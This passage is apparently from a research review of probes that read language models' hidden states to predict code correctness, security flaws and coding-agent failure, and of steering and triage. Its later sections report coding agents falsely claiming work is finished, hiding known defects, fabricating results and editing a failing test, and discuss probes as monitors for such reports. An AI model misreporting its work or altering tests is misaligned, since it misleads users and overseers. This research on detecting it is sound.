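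For each case the probe scored the vulnerable function and its fixed version separately. Wiryadi counted how often the vulnerable one scored higher, so guessing would give 50 percent. For comparison, he asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. The models answered without examples, with a few worked examples, or after reasoning step by step:

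| Reviewer | No examples | Worked examples | After reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

The probe ranked 61 to 67 percent of the pairs correctly, better than chance for every model. It also beat every form of prompting, but its lead over prompting with reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the smaller leads could be due to luck.

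Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable function the higher probability of "Yes" only 33.6 percent of the time. Reversing its answers would put the right function first in about 66 percent of cases, which is better than the probe. Perhaps a fix that adds a safety check also draws attention to the danger. As with program correctness, part of the probe's lead may therefore come from its labels, which determine the direction in which it ranks the pairs. DeepSeek-Coder also failed to give a verdict more often than the other models, so its prompted scores cover fewer cases.

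Written verdicts were much less useful than probabilities. Depending on the model and prompt, the reviewer gave the same verdict for the vulnerable function and its fix in 72 to 97 percent of cases, and got both right in only 1 to 13 percent.

Stronger models have a similar problem when they see only the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through online services, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The models gave the right verdict on both versions in 8 to 25 percent of pairs. In most of the rest, they flagged both versions or cleared both. The models could not run the code or look at the rest of the project, which a security agent normally can.

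Testing on new types of flaw lowered some of Wiryadi's scores more than others. For comparison, he had 169 cases with at least one of the four flaws from the training data. When both groups included fixes that changed several functions, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's probe was right in 79.8 percent of cases with familiar flaws and 69.4 percent with new ones. Llama's probe was right in 66.3 percent of cases with familiar flaws and 66.7 percent with new ones. Llama's probe, at least, seems to detect something that many kinds of vulnerability have in common. That common feature depends on how developers usually fix vulnerabilities.

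### What a fix adds to the code

Many fixes add a check, which makes the function longer. The fixed version was longer in 87.5 percent of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, so guessing that the shorter function is the vulnerable one would be right more often than any of their probes.

*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide how many layers to remove from a model before training it to identify vulnerabilities. The probes predict easily measured features of C and C++ code, such as its number of lines, about which hidden states contain plenty of information. *LPASS* finds the layer where these predictions work best, removes the later layers, and trains what remains. This method removed a third of the layers in BERT and 72 percent in a small Gemma model without losing precision. The paper's accuracy of 86.9 percent was measured on these retrained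 models, so it does not show how well a probe can find vulnerabilities.

To check whether their own probes relied on length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked separately at pairs of similar length and at pairs where the fix had removed code. They probed 67 open models and compared the results with a classifier that used only the words and symbols in the code. These are the percentages of pairs in which the vulnerable function scored higher:

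| Pairs | Number of pairs | Probe, median model | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 5 percent | 564 | 78 | 64 |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 55 | 45 |

The first row shows that the probe detects more than length or individual words. The second row shows that it detects little when a fix removes something, such as a call to a dangerous function. The probe seems to have learned to recognize protective code. That is useful when the vulnerability is a missing check, but it would not help when the flaw is something the code should not contain.

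Wiryadi does not compare his probes with a rule based on code length, so it is unclear how close such a rule would come to their 61 to 67 percent. His best probes also used the maximum value of each hidden-state dimension across the function. Adding code can raise this maximum but never lower it, which gives the probes an easy way to detect length.

### Ranking pairs and judging single functions

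All these paired results require two versions of a function to compare. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (October 2026), Melo, Catarino and colleagues tested how much is lost without the second version. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of C code, the main one with 1,618 pairs. For each layer, they fitted a mean-difference direction from the secure functions to the vulnerable ones.

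At most layers, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its fix in 87 to 88 percent of held-out pairs. A direction fitted on one family of flaws, such as memory errors, correctly ordered an average of 84 percent of pairs from other families, but was less accurate on injection flaws.

When Melo and colleagues used a linear probe to classify functions one at a time, the AUROC peaked at 0.648. After they removed the effect of code length from the hidden states, the best layer of each model scored between 0.64 and 0.66. A small neural network did no better. Probes were much better at distinguishing types of vulnerability, with a median AUROC of 0.877, but the code's subject matter probably makes that easier, since a database query looks quite unlike code that manages memory, whether or not either is safe.

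An example shows how a score can rank every pair correctly but fail on single functions. Suppose a probe gives these scores to four functions before and after a fix:

| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a settings file | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Resizes an image | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parses a network message | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Runs a system command | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all four pairs, so the probe's paired accuracy is 100 percent. But a tool that flags every function scoring above a single cut-off would classify at most five of the eight functions correctly. A cut-off of 0.81 catches one of the four vulnerabilities with no false alarms, while a cut-off of 0.21 catches all four but also flags three of the four fixed functions. The AUROC is 10 out of 16, or 0.625, close to what Melo and colleagues measured.

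The problem is that a function's score depends more on what the function does than on whether it is safe. Let b be the score of a function's fixed version and b + g the score of its vulnerable version. Comparing the two versions removes b and leaves only the gap g. A single function's score still includes b, which the tool does not know. If b follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and g is the same for every function, then

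AUROC = Φ( g / (σ√2) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.65 means that g is only about half of σ. In real data the gap also varies from pair to pair and is sometimes negative, which is why the measured paired accuracy is below 100 percent.

The pattern was the opposite for program correctness, where Qwen3-Coder's probe did much better across different problems than between programs for the same problem, largely because it could detect which problems were hard. In paired security data, every function appears once as vulnerable and once as fixed, so recognising the function does not help, and differences between functions only add noise.

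### An alarm on new code

A newly written function has no patched version to compare it with, so a tool that flags vulnerabilities has to use a cut-off score. Lbath and Amini built their detector, REVA, for this situation. REVA gives a model the function, a description of the threats to that part of the software, warnings from a static analyser and information about related code. Its probe combines the model's hidden states from four layers and learns which of the function's tokens to weight most.

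REVA was 59 to 60 percent accurate with each of three open models on 435 pairs from PrimeVul, with every function scored on its own. When asked for a verdict on the same prompt, the same models were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate, barely better than guessing. REVA took about a second per function. VulTriage, a system in which a model reasons over several steps, took between two and nine minutes per function and was no more accurate with any of the three models.

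With GLM-5.3-Flash, the best of the three, REVA labelled both versions correctly in 22.3 percent of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3 percent. In the other 75 percent, it gave both versions the same label. When the labels differed, they were right about nine times out of ten, much as in the example above. These ties also make Wiryadi's comparison of probes with written verdicts look less one-sided. His probes avoided ties because he compared their exact scores, and they too would produce many ties if those scores were converted to Yes or No.

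The test set contains equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, but most functions in real software are safe. REVA caught about 60 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 40 percent of the fixed ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 new functions were vulnerable, REVA would raise 60 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones. A developer would have to examine about 67 flagged functions for each vulnerability found. With a higher cut-off, REVA would raise fewer false alarms but miss more vulnerable functions.

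New code may also differ from the training data. With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA's accuracy was 66 percent in cross-validation on older functions and 60 percent on the test set, which contains newer ones. Holding out entire projects lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so the age of the code may matter more than which project it comes from.

Melo and colleagues suggest using the signal in code review instead, where the code is available from both before and after a proposed change. A tool could score both versions and flag changes that move the function's score towards the vulnerable end. It would still need a cut-off for how large a shift to flag, since the two scores nearly always differ, even when both versions are safe.

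Such a tool would also have to score edits unlike those in its training data, where the later version is always a security fix. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general, and they could not find enough C code with ordinary clean-up edits to test this. If tidying a function or adding an unrelated check lowers the score as much as a real fix does, the tool could approve a change that leaves the vulnerability in place.

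## Coding agents that edit and test over many steps

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands. It works on an existing software project over dozens of steps, whereas a model that writes a single function is given the whole task at the start and writes all the code in one go. In each step, the agent writes its reasoning and a command, for example to open a file, edit it or run tests. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. Researchers call the full record of these steps a trajectory.

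A probe's reading is harder to interpret when a coding agent edits and tests over many steps. The agent opens only some of the project's files, so a fault may depend on code that was never in its context. Every edit changes the program, so a label that is right at step 20 may be wrong at step 30. The context often contains test results, which a probe could pick up without detecting anything about the code. The agent also decides when to stop, which it usually does by reporting that the work is finished.

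### Reading the current state of the program

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained the first probes on how a program changes during an agent's run. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, with mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source agent program. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in several programming languages. Up to ten attempts per task produced 22,714 trajectories, with a median of 52 steps but only two edits.

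After each edit, they evaluated that version of the project and gave it four yes-or-no labels:

- whether the code parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's whole test suite
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether it has caused a regression, meaning that a test that passed at the start now fails

Each version's labels apply to everything the model writes until the next edit. The unedited project has labels too, so they also cover the steps before the first edit. Silva and colleagues recorded hidden states at every fifth token the model wrote, in five of its 40 layers, and fitted a logistic regression for each label and layer. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows the AUROC of the best layer:

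| Model and benchmark | Parses | Passes all tests | Fewer failing tests | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 0.571 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 0.587 | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.721 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Pro | 0.779 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.792 |

Probes predict whether the code passes all tests best from the middle layers. For Qwen on Verified, AUROC is 0.648 in the first layer, between 0.806 and 0.828 in the three middle layers, and 0.751 in the last. The middle layers' scores are so close that choosing the best layer after seeing the results hardly inflates the AUROC.

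Probes trained on one benchmark also work on the other. For predicting whether code passes all tests, AUROC falls by only 0.05 to 0.09, to about 0.77 or 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna. The two benchmarks are fairly similar, though, since in both the same agent program repairs real projects.

The parsing probes are weak on Verified, where more than 92 percent of the labels are positive. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance, which leaves few examples of broken code to learn from. On Pro, where only 52 to 57 percent are positive, the scores are much better. But the first layer already reaches 0.760 for Laguna and 0.727 for Qwen, almost as high as any later layer. A first-layer hidden state has passed through only one round of attention, so it mostly reflects the current token and simple features of the text. The probe may therefore be detecting the programming language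 or the project, if some projects fail the check more often than others. No parsing probe scores above 0.564 when tested on the other benchmark, which fits this explanation.

The other three labels have a different weakness. They are always negative before the first edit, because the tests for the reported problem still fail and nothing has changed yet. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the agent has edited anything, even if it detected nothing about the quality of the edit. Suppose half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and half of the rest belong to versions that pass. Such a probe would rank every passing token above the two-thirds of failing tokens that come before the first edit, and tie it with the other third. Its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/2 · 1/3, or 0.83.

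The proportions in this example are invented, so its match with the published 0.83 is a coincidence. But the cue is available to the probe, and half of Qwen's runs on Verified contain at most one edit. Scoring only the tokens after the first edit would show how much of the result depends on this cue.

### Predicting versions that do not exist yet

Silva and colleagues also trained look-ahead probes, which use the hidden state at one step to predict the program's label k steps later. They fitted a separate probe for each k from 0 to 50. To use the same tokens for every k, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, which excluded runs of 50 steps or fewer.

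For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro at k = 0. These figures differ from those in the table because they come from a different set of tokens. AUROC fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 until k = 50. Silva and colleagues call the distance over which prediction works the latent programming horizon and put it at roughly 25 steps. The curve flattens at that point, but prediction remains slightly better than chance beyond it.

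They interpret this as evidence that the agent represents programs it has not yet written. But because edits are rare, a look-ahead probe can often succeed by detecting only the current program's label. The runs average 3.5 edits, or about one every 15 steps. If edits came at random at that rate, the program would be unchanged about 70 percent of the time after five steps and about 18 percent after 25. Such a probe would therefore also predict well a few steps ahead and lose most of its accuracy by about 25 steps, much like the published curve.

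Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking only the tokens written while the project still fails its tests and checking whether the probe predicts which of them lead to a passing version within k steps. A probe that detects only whether the current program passes would do no better than guessing.

Whatever causes the plateau must last throughout a run. Task difficulty is the obvious candidate, as it was for probes on single functions, because a task that is hard at one step is still hard 50 steps later.

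### What the hidden states add to the transcript

Silva and colleagues conclude from an AUROC of 0.83 that information about whether the agent's code works is linearly decodable from its activations. They point out that the agent may not use this information. Their result also leaves open where the information comes from.

A probe's signal may come from test output. If an agent runs the tests and two fail, every later hidden state can draw on the reported failures. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how agents follow written rules, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the study checked. A probe that only repeats the test results would be of little use, since a developer can read them directly.

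However, results on the tests an agent can see may be a poor guide to results on the tests that determine the label. Benchmarks usually keep some tests hidden from the agent. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a project over several stages, only 52.7 percent of stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour when the agent's own last tests had passed. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the pass rates were 52.9 percent after passing self-tests and 47.9 percent after failing ones. If Silva and colleagues' agents wrote similarly uninformative tests, the test output could explain only a small part of the signal for full correctness. It could explain more of the regression signal, because agents can often run the project's existing tests.

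In Silva and colleagues' control with shuffled labels, probes scored 0.50. This result does not help identify the source of the original probes' signal, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to test output, task difficulty and the presence of an edit as well as to code quality.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified trajectories from the same dataset to compare successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Its probes used the hidden state at the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 to predict the outcome of the whole run. The average AUROC within a task was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, barely better than guessing. For Laguna, the sample was large enough to rule out an average above about 0.55.

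The probes did better when Silva and colleagues pooled different tasks, but three simple measures of the run's length so far did better still. For Laguna, they beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09. Within a task, these length measures were no better than chance. The hidden states also revealed the run's length almost perfectly, and sometimes the project, so the probes could have used both cues.

This makes difficulty a more likely explanation for the plateau. It does not refute the finding about the current program, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted only the final outcome, and only from the first ten turns, when many agents are still reading files. Failed runs also become easier to recognise later. On complete trajectories from this dataset, a classifier that used only the agent's visible behaviour reached 0.656 within a task.

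A better test of the current-program probes would compare attempts at the same task after the same number of edits, using only hidden states recorded between an edit and the next test run. It should also include a classifier that reads the transcript up to the same point. If the probe still did better than that classifier, the hidden states would contain information about the edit that is hard to obtain from the text. *Goal-Drift Probes*, a study of a Qwen agent doing simulated household tasks, used another control that would suit coding agents. It removed all linear information about the step number from the hidden states, and its score for predicting failure three steps ahead fell from 0.989 but stayed at or above 0.939. This control would not remove differences in difficulty.

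None of these comparisons would show that the agent uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier predicted from an agent's hidden states how decisively the agent would choose its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Adding the direction researchers would naturally pick, one linked to a particular action, made the agent choose that action 3.6 percent of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. But replacing the hidden states of all 12 tokens with those from another run redirected the choice in 20.8 percent of cases.

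### Early signs of a failing run

Agents often go wrong long before they stop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven leading models and found that the decisive error came after a median of seven steps. A second model monitoring the text caught 18.2 percent of the failures in real time, or 28.8 percent when it also received the task's requirements. Hidden states might provide earlier or more reliable warnings.

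In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for two behaviours that tend to develop in long runs. In overthinking, the agent keeps reasoning about information it already has. In overacting, it issues commands without taking recent output into account. The researchers labelled each step as overthinking, overacting or well balanced. For each of the two behaviours, they then found a direction in the hidden states that leads from balanced steps towards steps showing that behaviour. These directions separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.9.

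While the agent runs, TACT uses the directions to measure how far each step's hidden state has drifted towards either habit, and pulls the state back when the drift is too large. Across three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for Gemma-4-26B, and reduced the number of steps needed by up to 26 percent. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) later used the method with fixed settings and found gains of 2 to 7 percent.

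The improvement is evidence that changing these directions affects the agent's behaviour, which Silva and colleagues did not test for the directions they found. But the AUROC of 0.9 measures how well TACT recognises a kind of step, not how well it predicts failure, since a run can proceed in a balanced way and still end with a faulty program. Repetitive reasoning and hasty commands are also visible in the transcript, so a monitor without access to hidden states might recognise many of the same steps.

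Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success itself. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters worked on Bash, SQL and Python tasks for up to ten turns. The main probe averages the last-layer hidden states at the end of each command. For comparison, the researchers used the average probability of the agent's tokens and a classifier with 48 features of how those probabilities changed during the run. These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B:

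| Tasks | Average token probability | 48 probability features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |

Either the probe or a second method, based on how the hidden states change from step to step, scored best for every model and type of task. But each model attempted each task only once, so the scores may largely reflect how hard the tasks were. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because they can contain information from error messages in the context, while token probabilities reflect those messages only indirectly.

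Simple behavioural measures can be hard to beat. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (OpenInterpretability, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro and found runs in which a probe predicted success but the agent never declared itself finished. It puts this blind spot at 34 percent. In these runs the agent kept repeating a few kinds of command, and the paper could detect this by measuring how varied the commands were. *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), a follow-up with 99 of these runs, tested whether hidden states reveal the problem earlier or more accurately. The hidden states contained a real but weak signal, which was no better than counting commands.

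### Finished work that does not pass

Agents can also declare faulty code finished, which is a more worrying failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check every part of a feature. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete and the feature worked. The developer then tried to use it and got an error because the database lacked a column.

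Such reports are a common form of inaccuracy. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to a branch outside the pull request it was supposed to update.

An agent that makes a false report may have no internal sign of failure, because the fault may be in something its tests never covered. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a run where Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. The faults can also be very small. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collected failed attempts that agents had submitted as complete, and the median attempt from one of its two sources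 passed 98.4 percent of the tests.

In other runs, the agent dismisses evidence that is in its context. In another *Multi-step SWE* case, a DeepSeek agent saw that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks models to build other agents, found nine completion reports that the record contradicted. In some of them, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

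An agent can also identify a problem and then fail to report it. In one coding task in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, an agent had recognised a defect but overstated how complete its work was, based on limited test results. The benchmark's case studies suggest that agents often recognised the true state of their work but withheld constraints, overstated completion or relied on conclusions that later information had invalidated. These cases concern what the agents wrote and did, so they do not show whether the hidden states contained a warning. When the transcript shows that the agent noticed the problem, a monitor that reads the transcript could catch the omission without a probe.

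### Testing for doubt behind a completion claim

A probe would be most valuable when an agent says its work is finished and the transcript shows no problem, but the hidden states still predict failure. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested for this in coding agents. Silva and colleagues probed the whole run but did not report results for the final step or compare them with the agent's claim to be finished. Mammen and colleagues left out the final submit command, partly to stop the probe from relying on the command's wording, and did not ask the agents how confident they were.

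A direct test could work as follows:

1. Let an agent attempt each task several times, and keep the runs in which it says without reservation that the work is finished.
2. Run the hidden tests on the final code.
3. Score the hidden state at the end of the final message with a probe trained on other projects.
4. Continue a copy of each session and ask the agent for the probability that its code passes.
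5. Give the same transcript to a classifier or another model that has no access to the hidden states.
6. Compare how well the three scores separate passing from failing code within each task.

The possible results would mean different things:

| What separates passing from failing code | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the probe | The hidden states contain a warning that is missing from both the report and the agent's stated confidence |
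| The probe and the stated confidence | The agent can express the doubt when asked but did not volunteer it |
| The probe and the transcript classifier | The evidence is in the text, so an ordinary monitor could find it |
| None of them | These methods detect no sign of the failure |

Even the first result would not show that the agent had concealed anything. Researchers would also have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the agent's report became more cautious when the code was faulty.

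Probes need to be compared with the agent's stated confidence, although that confidence is usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22 to 35 percent of the tasks but consistently overestimated their chances. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence fell from 77 percent halfway through a run to 65 percent at completion, still well above the success rate of about 31 percent. Stated confidence may still be useful for ranking runs. *Last Step Matters* found that it predicted failure poorly for most of a run and much better at the end, so a probe that outperforms it at step 10 might not do so at the final message.

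Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, come closest to showing that hidden states can predict a false report. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for example because of a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could admit this or fabricate a result. A detector trained on hidden states from before the first revealing step distinguished the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.894. The AUROC was 0.904 when the last seven of those steps were left out, although only longer runs have that many.

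The tasks did not involve repairing code, and the obstacle was already in the agent's context whether it reported honestly or not. The detector therefore predicts how the agent will report a failure, not whether the work has failed. Li and colleagues also ran the model without random sampling, so honest and false reports came from different tasks. The detector may partly be detecting the situations in which this model tends to fabricate.

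In their second experiment, they added a direction derived from honest runs to the hidden states when the detector predicted a false report. This made 121 of 216 false reports honest, but it also made 13 of 48 honest reports false.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on false, evasive and incomplete reports from nine leading models working with everyday applications. Most of these models have closed weights, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead. Such a probe can serve as a monitor, but it cannot show what was in the original agent's hidden states.

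The closest attempt with a coding agent is *Truthgate* (2026), which gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks whose tests could not all pass. The host program recorded every edit and test run, and a Claude model judged whether the final report disclosed the failure. The agent declared itself finished in 13 of 36 runs and disclosed the problem each time. In nine of those 13, it had edited the contradictory test and reported doing so. A label based only on its actions would have wrongly counted these nine as false reports. There were therefore no false reports for the planned analysis of hidden states.

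The test needs many runs in which the agent falsely claims to have completed the task and, ideally, successful runs on the same tasks. Silva and colleagues' public dataset may already contain enough. Laguna has both solved and failed attempts on 203 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Qwen has both on 174. The recordings preserve the exact tokens, so researchers can recreate the hidden states. They would have to exclude runs that ended without a submission, check what the agent disclosed in the others, and continue each session to ask the agent how confident it is.

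## Using the signal to choose what to test and to steer the model

Developers can use a probe that predicts failure for triage and steering. In triage, they use its score to decide which programs to test more thoroughly, pass to a stronger reviewer or read themselves. In steering, they change the model's hidden states while it writes to try to improve the code.

### Deciding which programs to check

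Suppose coding agents declare 100 programs finished, and 30 of them are wrong. A probe flags 70 percent of the wrong programs and 20 percent of the right ones. Developers then check the 35 flagged programs, of which 21 are wrong. Checking 35 programs at random would find only 10 or 11 faulty ones, about half as many. But 9 of the 65 unflagged programs, about one in seven, are still wrong.

The balance depends on the cut-off score. If the scores of right and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, the rates in this example correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83, which is what Silva and colleagues measured for Qwen's agent runs. The same probe would give these results at other cut-offs:

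| Share of faults caught | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged | Total to check | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 70% | 21 | 14 | 35 | 9 |
| 90% | 27 | 33 | 60 | 3 |

The best cut-off depends on how much time checks and missed faults take up. Suppose each check takes 10 minutes and always finds the fault, and each missed fault takes up m minutes later. The total is then 350 + 9m minutes for checking only the 35 flagged programs, 1,000 for checking all 100, and 30m for checking none. Triage at the middle cut-off takes the least time of the three only if a missed fault takes up between about 17 and 72 minutes. If missed faults take up more than that, the developers should lower the cut-off or check everything. Triage therefore suits slow checks, such as a person's review or a long-running test suite. Developers can run quick automated tests on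 every program.

A program is generally worth checking if its probability of failure is higher than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed fault. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. A team with a fixed amount of reviewing time needs only a good ranking, because it can check the riskiest programs first and stop when time runs out. However, ranking several attempts at the same task is harder, as the comparisons with self-review showed.

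When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms, as the REVA example showed for security flaws. The checks can also miss faults. If a stronger model reviewed the 35 flagged programs in the first example and recognised 80 percent of their faults, it would find about 17 of the original 30.

Developers should also check a random sample of the unflagged programs. Checking 13 of the 65 would find about two of the nine missed faults on average. More importantly, regular samples would show whether the probe had lost accuracy on new code and provide labels for retraining it.

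### Running a probe in a product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed account of deploying probes. It describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the user's prompt and do not look for bugs in code, but the practical problems are similar. The work informed probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

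The main attraction of a probe is that it takes little compute. A linear probe on CodeLlama 7B performs 4,096 multiplications, while the model itself performs roughly seven billion for every token. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash when they asked it to classify the same prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

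Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. In this combination, called a cascade, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between, which were only about 8 percent of prompts. A cascade for code could accept the programs with the lowest risk, send uncertain ones to a stronger reviewer, and have the code-generating model rewrite those that will almost certainly fail.

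Kramár and colleagues set the cut-off by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real prompts are harmless. Developers checking code would probably choose different weights, because faulty programs are much more common than cyberattacks and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check.

Long inputs were the hardest for the probes. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts but 99 percent in long ones, where the harmful request was a tiny part of the text. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3 percent of attacks in long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

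Coding agents have the same problem, because a faulty edit may take up only a few lines of a very long trajectory, and averaging over the whole trajectory could hide it. Klassert's best method for finding faulty lines also relied on the most suspicious token, which suggests that taking the maximum over tokens could help with bugs as well.

Google can deploy such probes because it runs Gemini and can read its hidden states. Outside developers need either an open-weight model or the provider's cooperation. A provider could return a risk score with each program without revealing hidden states, but it would need programs with known test results to train the probe. Developers can also feed a closed model's code to an open model, as Zhang and colleagues did with agents' reports, but this requires an extra pass over the code.

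### Steering towards correct code

The simplest form of steering adds a vector to the hidden state, usually in one layer and at every token the model writes:

h_new = h + α · v

Here v is the correctness direction and α sets the strength. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. If more programs pass with steering, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, then the later layers respond to v in a way that affects correctness.

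Even if steering with v improves the code, we still wouldn't know what v represents, because it might work by making programs longer or more conventional. The results will also exaggerate the benefit unless they include the working programs that steering breaks.

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) concludes that a single direction in the residual stream mediates correctness in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, adding this direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9 and 11.7 percent, respectively. The paper also reports that a direction's ability to separate passing from failing programs is not enough to predict whether steering along it will work.

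This is the strongest evidence so far that a correctness direction causally affects how a model writes ordinary software. However, the figures are the best results across layers and strengths, so a developer who had to choose both beforehand might see a smaller gain. Other experiments have been less successful.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for narrower directions in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, as does PtTrust, the system for ranking risky lines, but theirs rewrites each hidden state as a list eight times as long, with most entries at zero. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction in the space of hidden states. Ideally, a feature stands for one recognisable concept, whereas an ordinary direction may mix several.

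For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose the feature with the largest value of

separation = (share of solved problems where it is active) − (share of failed problems where it is active)

The best feature scored only 0.221. Feature activity was measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the feature could reflect how hard the problem was.

Adding its direction repaired 4.04 percent of the failing programs. One of these was meant to count each character in a string but gave every character a count of zero, and the steered version counted them correctly. But steering broke 14.66 percent of the working programs. Without steering, the model solves 29.9 percent of the problems, so out of 1,000 programs, steering would repair about 28 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate by about 1.5 points.

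Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when another feature predicts a failure, and they also recommend that feature as an alarm for developers. Its F1 is 0.821, but about 70 percent of the programs fail, so an alarm that flagged every program would have an F1 of 0.82. The feature's AUROC is only about 0.6, and its precision and recall imply that it flags nearly all of the working programs too. Using it to decide when to steer would therefore prevent little of the damage that steering does to working programs.

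A better probe would help only slightly. With the probe from the triage example, which flags 70 percent of failures and 20 percent of working programs, steering would repair about 20 programs in 1,000 and break about 9, raising the pass rate by about one point. This assumes that steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged programs.

Tahimic and Cheng also removed the steering direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write to it. This broke 83.6 percent of the working programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0 percent. The model clearly depends on the direction, but its output often degenerated into comments or empty text. The direction may therefore be necessary for writing any code at all, rather than for writing correct code.

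### Reading without repairing

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared reading and steering in diffusion models, which can still revise a program after generating most of it. They fitted mean-difference directions in six models and compared attempts at the same problem. Peak AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. Chiu and Liu's study of diffusion models did not compare attempts at the same problem.

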